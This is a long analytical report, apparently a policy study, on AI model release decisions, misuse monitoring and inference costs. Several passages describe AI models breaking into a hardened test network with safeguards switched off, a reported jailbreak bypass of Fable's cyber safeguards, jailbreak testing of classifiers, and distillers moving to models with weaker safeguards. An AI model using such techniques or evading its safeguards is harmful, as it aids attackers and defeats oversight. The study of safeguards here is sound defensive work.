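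The test probably overstates s, because criminals can try again. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 59%, unless OpenAI closed the account first.

### Marginal risk and its critics

The term (1 − u) in the calculation represents marginal risk. When u is 1, the release adds no harm, however much damage criminals do.

Supporters of open models often argue that u is high. In August 2025, AI Frontiers argued that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, and that there was little evidence that open models materially raised catastrophic risk. For ordinary crime, the argument has held up fairly well. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, finds that attackers use AI to improve phishing messages, copy websites and carry out parts of an attack. He has seen little sign that they commonly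 use it to discover new flaws, since flaws that are years old still work. Criminals who only need better phishing messages can choose from many models.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) applied similar reasoning to the most capable models, arguing that if freely available models have caught up, restricting Mythos no longer keeps its abilities from criminals. In June, they had not quite caught up. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber capabilities of any open model at its release but was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

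One criticism of marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one, as when developers compare each new model only with its nearest rival. *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, instead examines how total risk changes across levels of access. Its working group concluded that fraud, attacks on infrastructure and other malicious use all increase as access widens. That conclusion rests on interviews, a survey and expert discussion, so it reflects what specialists expect more than what has happened. It also does not show whether withholding one model would help.

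A second criticism concerns the burden of proof. AI Frontiers argues that no one should restrict an open model without specific and compelling evidence of harm. This standard is reasonable for fraud, because the evidence would arrive in time to act on it. But the first compelling evidence of a rare catastrophic risk might be the catastrophe itself, and by then the developer could not recall the weights.

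Critics can also point out that an available tool may not be cheap, reliable or easy to use. A new model that removes these obstacles can attract criminals who would not have bothered before. An estimate of u based on whether a determined expert could have done the same thing elsewhere will then be too high.

### Estimating u from the gap between open and closed models

One way to estimate u is to measure how long open models take to match the best closed model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* does this using Epoch AI's combined index of hacking ability. In October 2026, GLM-5.3, the leading open model on that index, scored about the same as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

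Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did the same for general ability. For each open model, he looked for the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, but the gap grows daily until someone releases a better open model.

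AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the two models roughly equal at attacking three new simulated networks, which had stronger defences than the ones AISI used earlier. Kimi's weights came out just under five months after Mythos 5, so restricting Mythos 5 gave defenders that much extra time against this kind of attack.

| Measured by | Ability compared | Gap |
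|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 6 for Ergo |
| AISI, December 2026 | Cyber | About 5 months |

Some of these figures may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers cannot train on questions they haven't seen, so the private benchmarks may be the better guide. But AISI did not try hard to get the best performance from the open models it tested in July, so it may have underrated them slightly.

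To convert the gap in months into a share of misuse, suppose criminals would misuse a model evenly over one year, after which a better one replaces it, and that they could do the same things with an open model as soon as one caught up. With a gap of six and a half months, they could have done the last five and a half months of misuse anyway, so u, the share they could have done anyway, is about 0.46. With a gap of three months, u is 0.75. Commercial access beats open access above a ratio of about 220 with the longer gap and about 476 with the shorter one.

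The longer gap is the right one to use for hacking, because that is what it measures. For scam messages, u is probably higher than either figure, because open models have been able to write them for years. The yearly average also doesn't show how abruptly u can change. When no open model can yet do something dangerous, u is close to 0, and it rises close to 1 once one catches up.

### What a model can do with its safeguards off

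The best recent evidence of what attackers would gain comes from a test that AISI published on 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest AISI had built. It had stronger security than AISI's earlier networks and, unlike them, no weak path deliberately left for the model to find. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and gave the models no human help.

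GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in June, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed theories, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in its networks before.

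Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching Zero Energy's network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might notice an intruder within 15 hours and shut it out. But many organisations have weaker defences than Zero Energy and nobody on duty at night. At $168 a run, a gang could attack 100 of them for $16,800 and would need only one attack to succeed.

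OpenAI's customers get these models with safeguards. If OpenAI published the weights, anyone could create something close to the version AISI tested. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026. If open models follow six or seven months later, as past gaps suggest, one of similar ability would appear in March or April 2027, but AISI warned in July that open models might not repeat the most recent jumps as quickly. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest network in AISI's comparison of the two.

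### Publishing at the frontier or waiting

AI Frontiers makes the fullest case for publishing the most capable models. It argues that if open models always lag behind closed ones, businesses and public agencies will have to rent their most important tools from a few companies, on terms they cannot inspect or control. It also argues that developers are only one of many safeguards, since banks can block suspicious payments and security companies can fix flaws. It would accept requiring developers to get outside testing before release and share the findings with government.

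The loss of Fable in June supports the warning about dependence. But two of the best models can now break into a hardened network for a few hundred dollars, so the claim that such models give attackers only negligible advantages no longer holds for hacking.

Delay helps only if defenders use what AISI calls their preparation time to fix flaws, and so far they have fixed them slowly. In May, Anthropic expected its open-source scans to yield about 3,900 real and serious flaws. About five months into the project, maintainers had fixed 421 flaws, even by the dashboard's higher count. At that pace, fixing all 3,900 would take almost four years, but the gap lasts about half a year. The pace should improve as reports reach maintainers and they get more help.

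The calculation at the start of this section supports delaying open release rather than ruling it out permanently. While no open model can match a dangerous capability, u is 0, and commercial access is better than open access whenever the ratio h/b is above about 119. Once an open model has caught up, u is close to 1, and keeping the weights private deprives users of some benefit while preventing very little harm. On this reasoning, a developer would hold back its weights until a rival published an equivalent model, then publish its own.

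That rule works for one developer, but if every company waited for another to release first, no open model would catch up and the delay would never end. It also rewards the least cautious company, whose release determines when the others can release.

A better rule would tie the delay to defenders' progress. A developer could hold back the weights while organisations with early access were still fixing serious flaws quickly, and publish the number of fixes each month so that outsiders could check. In the meantime, it could release a version with less hacking skill, although Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro and the model was still on a par with Mythos 5. If the monthly fixes dwindled while thousands of flaws remained, more waiting would do little for security, and the developer would do better to pay for maintainers.

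## Monitoring violations: the work, the errors and the cost

How much misuse a deployer stops depends on how well it can find a few malicious sessions among millions of harmless ones. Classifiers do most of the searching, but people still have to write the rules, investigate serious cases, hear appeals and repair the safeguards.

### One suspected violation from start to finish

In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, to spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic describes what followed in its September report on misuse.

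Enforcement starts with written rules, and Anthropic's rules for cybersecurity sort requests into four categories. Fable's classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware. They are also meant to block high-risk uses, such as developing exploits, even though security professionals need these for their work. They let through many low-risk requests and are meant to allow harmless ones, such as debugging. Rules for biology are harder to write because the same experiment can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon.

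A classifier then applies the rule automatically. In this case it blocked the request outright, but on Fable 5, which Anthropic released the following month, it would have triggered a fallback instead. Users can also start a case. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a system that combines automatic detection with user reports.

Anthropic's staff investigated the request even though the classifier had already stopped it. The application described civilian researchers but placed their work at a military research institute. The investigators traced it to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

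Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform and shared its findings with governments and the other AI companies affected. For a lesser violation, it may only send a warning. According to its help page, warnings to API customers depend on the level of violations across the whole account, so a single violating request may not trigger one.

A banned user can log in and fill in an appeal form, and staff then review the ban. If Anthropic pauses a whole organisation, its members can request a review. Anthropic warns on its help page that replies are taking longer than normal, so a company that depends on Claude could lose days of work even if its access is restored.

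The last step is to repair the safeguards. Anthropic used its findings from this case to improve them, but the platform's developer regained access within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended any harm. Even after a block, an investigation and a round of bans, whether the research was dangerous remained a matter of judgement.

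### Why most alerts are false

Few cases can get this much attention. Malicious use is so rare that even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alerts.

Suppose a deployer handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It produces 95 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 1,050 is real. At five minutes each, reviewing the alerts takes about 8,300 hours a day, or more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. To reduce this workload, the deployer has to flag fewer harmless sessions. Catching the other five malicious sessions would barely change it.

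A provider can reduce the number of alerts its reviewers read by first sending flagged sessions to a second, more careful classifier. Suppose this classifier also catches 95% of the malicious sessions it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would then have about 1,090 alerts a day instead of 100,000.

That assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. If one wrongly flags a lecture on computer viruses, the other may well do the same. The last column of the table is therefore based on the second classifier wrongly flagging 10% of the harmless sessions it receives.

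| | One classifier | Two, with unrelated mistakes | Two, with similar mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions flagged, out of 100 | 95 | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | About 100,000 | About 1,000 | About 10,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.1% | 8% | 0.9% |
| Hours of review a day | About 8,300 | 91 | 841 |

Even in the last column, the second stage removes about 90% of the review work, but the system misses about five more malicious sessions because a session reaches a reviewer only if both classifiers flag it. The deployer can recover some of these by lowering the first classifier's threshold for flagging. This does not inconvenience honest users, since the first classifier only passes sessions to the second and never refuses requests.

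### What the screening costs

Classifiers need extra computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured this overhead for a system that Anthropic designed to stop jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a set of rules about permitted and forbidden content, and used it to generate training examples for the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but this estimate is rough because it is based on only about 19 extra refusals.

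The successor to the 2025 design uses two stages. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first built a single classifier that reads each answer alongside the request that produced it. It resisted attacks better than the 2025 design but cost about 50% more to run. They then put a smaller classifier in front of an updated version. The smaller classifier costs about a third as much per exchange as the updated one. It checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them on to the larger classifier.

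If the small classifier costs one unit per exchange and the large one costs three, running the small one on 100 exchanges and the large one on 10 of them costs 130 units, compared with 300 for running the large one on all 100. The small classifier accounts for 77% of the 130 units, so it was the obvious place to look for further savings.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces while writing its answer. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. The finished system cost one-fortieth as much to run as the single classifier. If the 2025 overhead still applied, the single classifier would have added about 36% to the cost of running the model, and the finished system about 1%. These percentages are rough because the overhead also depends on the size of the protected model.

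The finished system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, the 10 million sessions in the example would produce 5,000 alerts and 417 hours of review a day, compared with about 3,200 hours at the 2025 rate of 0.38%. Even if the alerts included all 100 malicious sessions, 98% of the alerts would be false.

A low refusal rate is of little use if the classifiers miss real attacks. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the finished system without finding one technique that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. Experts outside the paid testing programme had found such techniques for the earlier two-stage version, though only with substantial effort and automated tools. The classifiers also had a fairly narrow task. They were meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which most customers never ask about.

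### Fable 5's safety margin

Cybersecurity is harder to screen because attackers and ordinary programmers ask for similar things. At launch, Anthropic said that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered any safeguard. If there were 10 million sessions a day, 5% would be 500,000, and spending five minutes reading each would take almost 42,000 hours. The fallback for these sessions therefore has to work without a reviewer.

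Many of these triggers were deliberate. A deployer can adjust how suspicious a request must look before a classifier acts. Anthropic sets this threshold low enough to catch some requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". The margin was much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a minor jailbreak may unlock only the harmless requests in the margin.

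The margin can be expensive. Suppose a lower threshold in the earlier example raised the share of malicious sessions caught from 95% to 99%, and the share of harmless ones flagged from 1% to 5%. The deployer would stop four more malicious sessions a day but interrupt 400,000 more harmless ones. If each interruption cost a user $1 in lost time, the change would be worthwhile only if the average malicious session did more than $100,000 of damage. Fallback makes the margin easier to justify because a user who gets an answer from a good model loses less than one who gets a refusal.

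The work also takes skilled staff away from other projects, and a smaller developer might have no one to reassign. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams.

The classifier that Anthropic added before Fable's return in July stops the reported bypass in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Millions of coding requests have nothing to do with the bypass, so even a small rise in false positives can affect many more people than the bypass did.

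Biology users were affected most at launch, when Fable redirected almost all their questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this on the grounds that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed everyone else's access by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the 7 August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%.

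Anthropic improved its cyber safeguards in September and expected those on Fable 5.1 to intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of this reduction came from a rule change that lets Fable look for software vulnerabilities. Requests that Anthropic now permits no longer trigger the classifier, even if it is no better at telling attackers from defenders.

These percentages measure the drop in interruptions, which customers notice, but a classifier can also interrupt less by missing more harmful requests. Anthropic checked that the new biology classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Publishing a miss rate with each reduction would let outsiders judge whether the added convenience had made the system less safe.

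### Rating a jailbreak

Developers also have to repair safeguards when someone finds a way past them, and decide which reports are urgent. In June, Anthropic and the US government had no shared standard for judging the jailbreak reported in Fable.

Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores on four questions:

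- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

If assessors judge on the first question that the attacker gains nothing, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise that level, for example if no quick repair is possible, but they cannot lower it.

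Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws. A flaw's basic score in that system stays the same over time, whereas a jailbreak's level can fall as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before then would have been severe, but it would now score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

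This scale scores marginal risk, so assessors still have to know what every other model can do, which was disputed in June. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was right, the reported jailbreak would have scored at or near zero, but an official who doubted the comparison would also have doubted the score. With the scale, both sides would at least have known which fact to check. An outside body could do the scoring so that developers do not grade their own safeguards.

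For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms their severity. It is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and it invites security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks through HackerOne, a service for reporting flaws.

### Patterns that no single request reveals

The classifiers described so far judge one exchange or conversation at a time. Distillation is hard to catch this way because individual requests are often ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Any business might send such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

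In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September report gives newer counts for some of those companies and for several others.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | Over 151 million, May to July |
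| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new count |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None reported | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | None reported | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

The table shows how much copying can take place before a developer stops it. It does not give a reliable growth rate, because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at finding these campaigns.

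Spreading exchanges over many accounts makes each account look normal. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports an earlier count that Anthropic published in June for Alibaba. Between 22 April and 5 June, more than 25,000 accounts produced 28.8 million exchanges, an average of about 26 per account per day, which an active customer could easily match. At the campaign's peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million a day, or up to about 860 each, which is much easier to notice.

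Investigators therefore look for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods and synchronised traffic. Some links are misleading because resellers mix copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Banning accounts individually achieves little against such a network. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

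Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a network of accounts and act against all of them together. It can also require a user it suspects to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. This makes replacement accounts harder to obtain, but honest customers flagged by mistake also have to hand over identity documents.

The safeguards can change what distillers do even when they do not stop them. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best model, but gave up after the cyber safeguards spoiled its results. Its staff then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and a model from another American company because they judged the safeguards on those to be weaker.

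### Keeping records for 30 days

A deployer can't link requests made on different days without keeping some record of them. A conversation about a weakness in a company's software and a later one about remote access may each be innocent on their own. OpenAI's Aleah Houze uses this example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) to explain why OpenAI needs to see activity over time.

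Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models serves the same purpose. Anthropic says the rule doesn't affect consumers, because it already kept their conversations. It promises not to train models on the business records, logs each time an employee views them, and deletes them after 30 days in almost all cases.

These promises limit the privacy risk but do not remove it. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged advice, and a drug company's may contain reports about patients. A thief who broke into Anthropic's systems could find a month of this material under the 30-day rule, but would find none under zero retention. Customers also told Anthropic that adding another company to those holding their data meant notifying their own customers and updating contracts.

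The records can expose people who never chose to use Claude. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. The requests included surveillance footage of one person and working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic's investigators had good reason to examine this traffic, but the people whose information it contained had no say in who read it.

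There is also evidence that keeping no records helps people hide their activity. The platform behind the chikungunya application used a zero-retention service to conceal what its users were asking. After the bans, those users still reached Claude through partners that kept no records. Even a 30-day retention period is fairly short for an investigation. The Alibaba campaign that Anthropic reported in June lasted 45 days, so 30 days of records could never have included all its prompts at once.

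Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is meant to reduce this conflict by leaving the records in the customer's own cloud storage. The customer can also hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches recent traffic for signs of serious misuse and sends any alerts to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic charges nothing for the service, though the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. OpenAI has previewed a system that it says can detect risks over time without giving OpenAI access to sensitive customer data.

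Moving review to the customer works well against a stolen API key or a dishonest employee, because the customer also wants to catch them. It also spreads out the review work described in the base-rate example, since a bank's own staff can quickly tell whether a strange request came from its security team. It works badly if the customer is the one misusing the model, because the alert would warn them. Anthropic therefore has to choose carefully which customers are eligible. Until the system is ready, those customers can use Fable with zero retention, which means Anthropic is accepting the gap in its records that the 30-day rule was meant to close.

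### Bans and appeals

Bans have risen much faster than any team of reviewers could have grown. The January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. The July edition lists 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many. The table also includes the totals that Anthropic published in February and August 2025.

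| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5% |

The latest total works out to about 63,000 bans a day. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take people more than 5,000 hours a day, so software probably makes most of these decisions. Fake accounts created in bulk may explain much of the increase, but the totals do not separate bans on those accounts from bans for dangerous requests or for using Claude in a country where it isn't offered.

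Appeals against Anthropic's bans have become more likely to succeed. The company overturned about 1,700 bans in the second half of 2025, equal to 3% of the number of appeals, and 42,000 in the first half of 2026, equal to 11%. The automatic systems may be making more mistakes, or the reviewers may have become more willing to correct them.

The error rate for all bans is unknown because about 96% of banned users never appealed. The 42,000 successful appeals amount to 0.4% of the bans in that half-year. If Anthropic had been wrong about 11% of all bans, it would have wrongly excluded 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably much closer to 42,000 than to 1.2 million, because someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal. But some honest users will also have given up and opened an account with a competitor. Anthropic could narrow the range by reviewing a random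 sample of unchallenged bans and publishing the result.

### More languages, resellers and open weights

Wider access makes monitoring more complicated as well as increasing its volume. Each new language needs reviewers who can read it and training examples for the classifiers. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million daily sessions are in Swahili, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of them because it has seen few Swahili examples. That would produce 5,000 false alerts a day, enough work for 52 Swahili-speaking reviewers. The deployer's overall false-positive rate would rise only from 1% to 1.04%, so it would be hard to tell from the published average that Swahili sessions were wrongly flagged five times as often as others.

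Small samples can also hide the problem. If 1% of the 5,000 conversations used to test the 2025 classifiers had been in Swahili, the researchers would have had 50 to examine. At the average rate, they would have expected no extra refusals in those 50.

Resellers separate the developer from the person making the request. When the reseller is an authorised cloud company, the developer may have to ask it for records or action, but the two can negotiate who does what. An unauthorised reseller hides its customers on purpose. Anthropic found one account that appeared to belong to a single user but was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, and it exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Banning the account cut off all of those customers, whether or not they had done anything dangerous, and left Anthropic with little information about who they were.

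With open weights, the developer has no traffic to screen and no accounts to review. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use. Major providers already have working technology for 15 of them, but its ratings cover commercial services and assume that the deployer cooperates. None of the 20 was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

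The developer of an open model doesn't pay to monitor private copies, but other people pay for the misuse that monitoring would have caught. A bank, for example, has to detect more fraud. Monitoring closed models can also send more users to open ones. After Anthropic's bans, the developer of the virologists' platform changed it to send biology questions to other, more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for that change, so Anthropic had evidence of where the questions were going but could not see the answers.

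## Computing cost and latency as the user base grows

Screening adds little to the cost of a hosted model, perhaps 1% with Anthropic's newest classifiers. Running the model itself costs far more, but each answer gets cheaper as more people share a machine, up to a point. After that, either users wait longer or the deployer pays for more machines.

### How one machine serves many users

A model first reads the prompt, processing many tokens at once. It then writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

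Umans, a company that runs open models, explains in its blog post *Kimi K3 from day zero* that the speed of reading a prompt depends mainly on how fast the processors can calculate. Writing the answer depends mainly on how fast they can fetch the model's weights from memory, because they need the weights again for every token. The two stages slow each other down when they share a machine, so one user's 300-page report can delay other users' answers. In one of its set-ups, Umans reads prompts on one eight-processor machine and writes the answers on another.

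The machine also stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text to generate the next token. This key-value cache grows with the length of the conversation, and each user needs a separate one.

Each time the processors fetch the model's weights from memory, they can generate the next token for many users' conversations. This technique, called batching, is the main reason a shared model is cheaper than a private one. A larger batch increases throughput, the total number of tokens the machine produces each second. It also increases latency, the time each user waits, because the processors must process more conversations before anyone receives another token.

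### An example with Llama 3.1

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B dates from 2024, but it is a simple example because it uses all its weights for every token. At 8-bit precision, the weights take up 405 GB. Eight H100 processors together have 640 GB of memory and can read from it at 26,800 GB per second.

Suppose each conversation needs 2 GB. Solaiman and colleagues put the longest input the model accepts, 128,000 tokens, at 123 GB, so 2 GB holds about 2,100 tokens, or a few pages of text. To write one token for each of B users, the processors read the weights once and each user's 2 GB once:

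time per token = (405 + 2B) ÷ 26,800 seconds

The last column of the table uses a rent of $2.74 an hour for each H100, or $21.92 for all eight. The $2.74 figure was the mid-October price in an index of actual rentals, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Users at once | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second in total | Cost per million tokens |
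|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 66 | $92 |
| 8 | 64 | 509 | $12 |
| 32 | 57 | 1,829 | $3.33 |
| 64 | 50 | 3,218 | $1.89 |
| 117 | 42 | 4,907 | $1.24 |

Going from one user to 64 slows responses for each user by about a quarter but reduces the cost per token by 98%. A deployer with few users therefore pays far more per answer than one with many, even with the same model and machine.

The weights leave 235 GB of memory for conversations, which is enough for 117 users, so the 118th needs a second machine. If the deployer then splits the users evenly between the two machines, the cost per token rises from $1.24 to about $2.01. One more machine would make little difference to a company with thousands, but a small company might delay admitting new customers until it had enough of them to fill the second machine.

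Long conversations use much more memory than short ones. One user with the longest possible input takes up as much memory as 61 users with short inputs, and the machine does not have enough memory for two users with inputs that long. The number of users is therefore only a rough guide to how much computing they need.

### What the example leaves out

The formula covers only the time spent reading memory. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) presents a model that also accounts for arithmetic and the time processors take to exchange data. The example also leaves out the time spent reading prompts and the memory needed for the serving program's working data.

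These omissions probably exaggerate the savings from batching. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which increasing simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6. The formula predicts a factor of five for the same increase. The experiment used different models and processors, so it doesn't test the formula directly, but deployers should expect smaller savings than the table shows.

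Other techniques make real systems faster than the example. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them together, which takes less time than generating them one by one. With this technique, vLLM increased Kimi K3's speed from 118 to 370 tokens a second per user on 16 Nvidia GB300 processors.

Many newer models, including Kimi K3, use only some of their weights for each token, so a machine serving one user reads far fewer of them per token. The saving shrinks in a large batch, because different users' tokens use different weights. The machine must still keep all the weights in memory, because the next token could use any of them.

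Measurements on Kimi K3 show the same trade-off as the Llama example. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* tested the model on Nvidia's B300 processors with coding tasks. When each user received 30 tokens a second, each processor handled 7,855 tokens a second in total, including prompts. At 200 tokens a second per user, the total fell to 2,027.

### Why waiting times rise suddenly

New requests have to queue once a machine's memory is full. vLLM (2026) describes this happening with the open model DeepSeek-V3.2. When the model's weights were stored at 8-bit precision, conversations often filled all the memory available for them. Storing the weights at 4-bit precision freed enough memory that the same requests took up only about 25% of the space available for conversations.

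In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, requests arrive at random, vary in length, and go through a single server one at a time. The average total time is then:

total time = service time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of time the server is busy. If an answer takes 10 seconds to produce, a user waits 20 seconds in total at 50% utilisation, 50 seconds at 80% and 200 seconds at 95%. Going from 80% to 95% adds less than a fifth to the traffic but quadruples the wait.

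A machine that batches requests responds much faster under heavy load than one that handles them one at a time. If it had 64 independent slots, each 95% busy, the standard formula for several servers gives an average total time, including waiting, of about 1.2 times the service time, compared with 20 times for a single server. The wait is short because one of the 64 answers in progress is nearly always about to finish. Large deployers therefore have a lower cost per token and can also keep their machines busier than small deployers can without making people wait longer.

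Pooling doesn't help if requests arrive faster than the machines can answer them. The queue then grows until some users give up. A deployer can keep spare machines for busy periods, but it pays for them all day. Otherwise it has to ration access.

### How deployers ration

The most direct method is price. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2. Its fast mode offers up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price, $16 and $80. Willison describes Moonshot's similar priority service for Kimi K3.1 Pro as two to three times faster at twice the price.

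Faster service costs more because the deployer has to run smaller batches. In SemiAnalysis's tests of Kimi K3, increasing the speed 2.5 times, from 30 to 75 tokens a second per user, made each token about 1.7 times as expensive. If the same ratio holds for Claude, doubling the price mostly covers the extra cost. Very high speeds cost far more. In one configuration from SemiAnalysis's *InferenceX Articles*, giving each user about ten times the speed cut total throughput by a factor of about 30.

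Customers can pay less for requests that can wait. Fable 5 was half price for such requests, according to Emergent's *Claude Fable 5 Pricing*. A deployer can process them when its machines would otherwise be idle.

Rate limits cap how much each customer can use in a given period, so that one customer can't take up all the computing capacity. Limits on tokens are fairer than limits on requests, which do little to restrict very long prompts. Claude subscribers have weekly limits, and Anthropic can let them use an expensive model for only part of their weekly limit.

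Anthropic combined several of these methods when it launched Fable 5, expecting demand to be very high and hard to predict. It gave customers who paid by the token full access immediately. It planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, then add it back when Anthropic had enough capacity. The government's order interrupted this plan after three days.

| Date in 2026 | Customers who pay by the token | Subscribers |
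|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Full access | Included until 22 June, then only with extra credits |
| 12 June | Suspended under the government's order | Suspended under the government's order |
| 1 July | Restored, with cloud resellers to follow | Included for up to half of weekly limits until 7 July, then only with credits |
| 20 July | Access continues | Included at about half the usual limits on the Max and Team Premium plans; credits needed on Pro and Team Standard |

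Anthropic didn't keep to the 7 July date. In *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, Mehta (2026) stressed that this restriction was the company's own decision, not the government's. Anthropic then extended the included period several times. In *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all*, Sood (2026) reported that the company attributed the phased launch to unexpectedly high demand. Anthropic gave Pro and Team Standard subscribers a single $100 credit, enough for two million output tokens at Fable 5's launch price, excluding the cost of prompts.

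Subscribers probably came last because they pay a fixed fee. Anthropic earns more when customers who pay by the token use the model more, but extra use by subscribers requires more computing without bringing in more revenue. The order in which Anthropic admitted people is therefore consistent with both a shortage of machines and a wish to serve the most profitable customers first.

### What free users cost

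Solaiman and colleagues note that most popular models are free to use within limits, but there is little public evidence of what this costs the companies.

As a rough estimate from the Llama example, with 64 users on a machine, generating ten 500-token answers costs about one cent. Providing that many answers daily to a hundred million people would cost almost $1 million a day. The real figure could be several times higher because the deployer must also pay to process prompts, screen them and keep spare machines.

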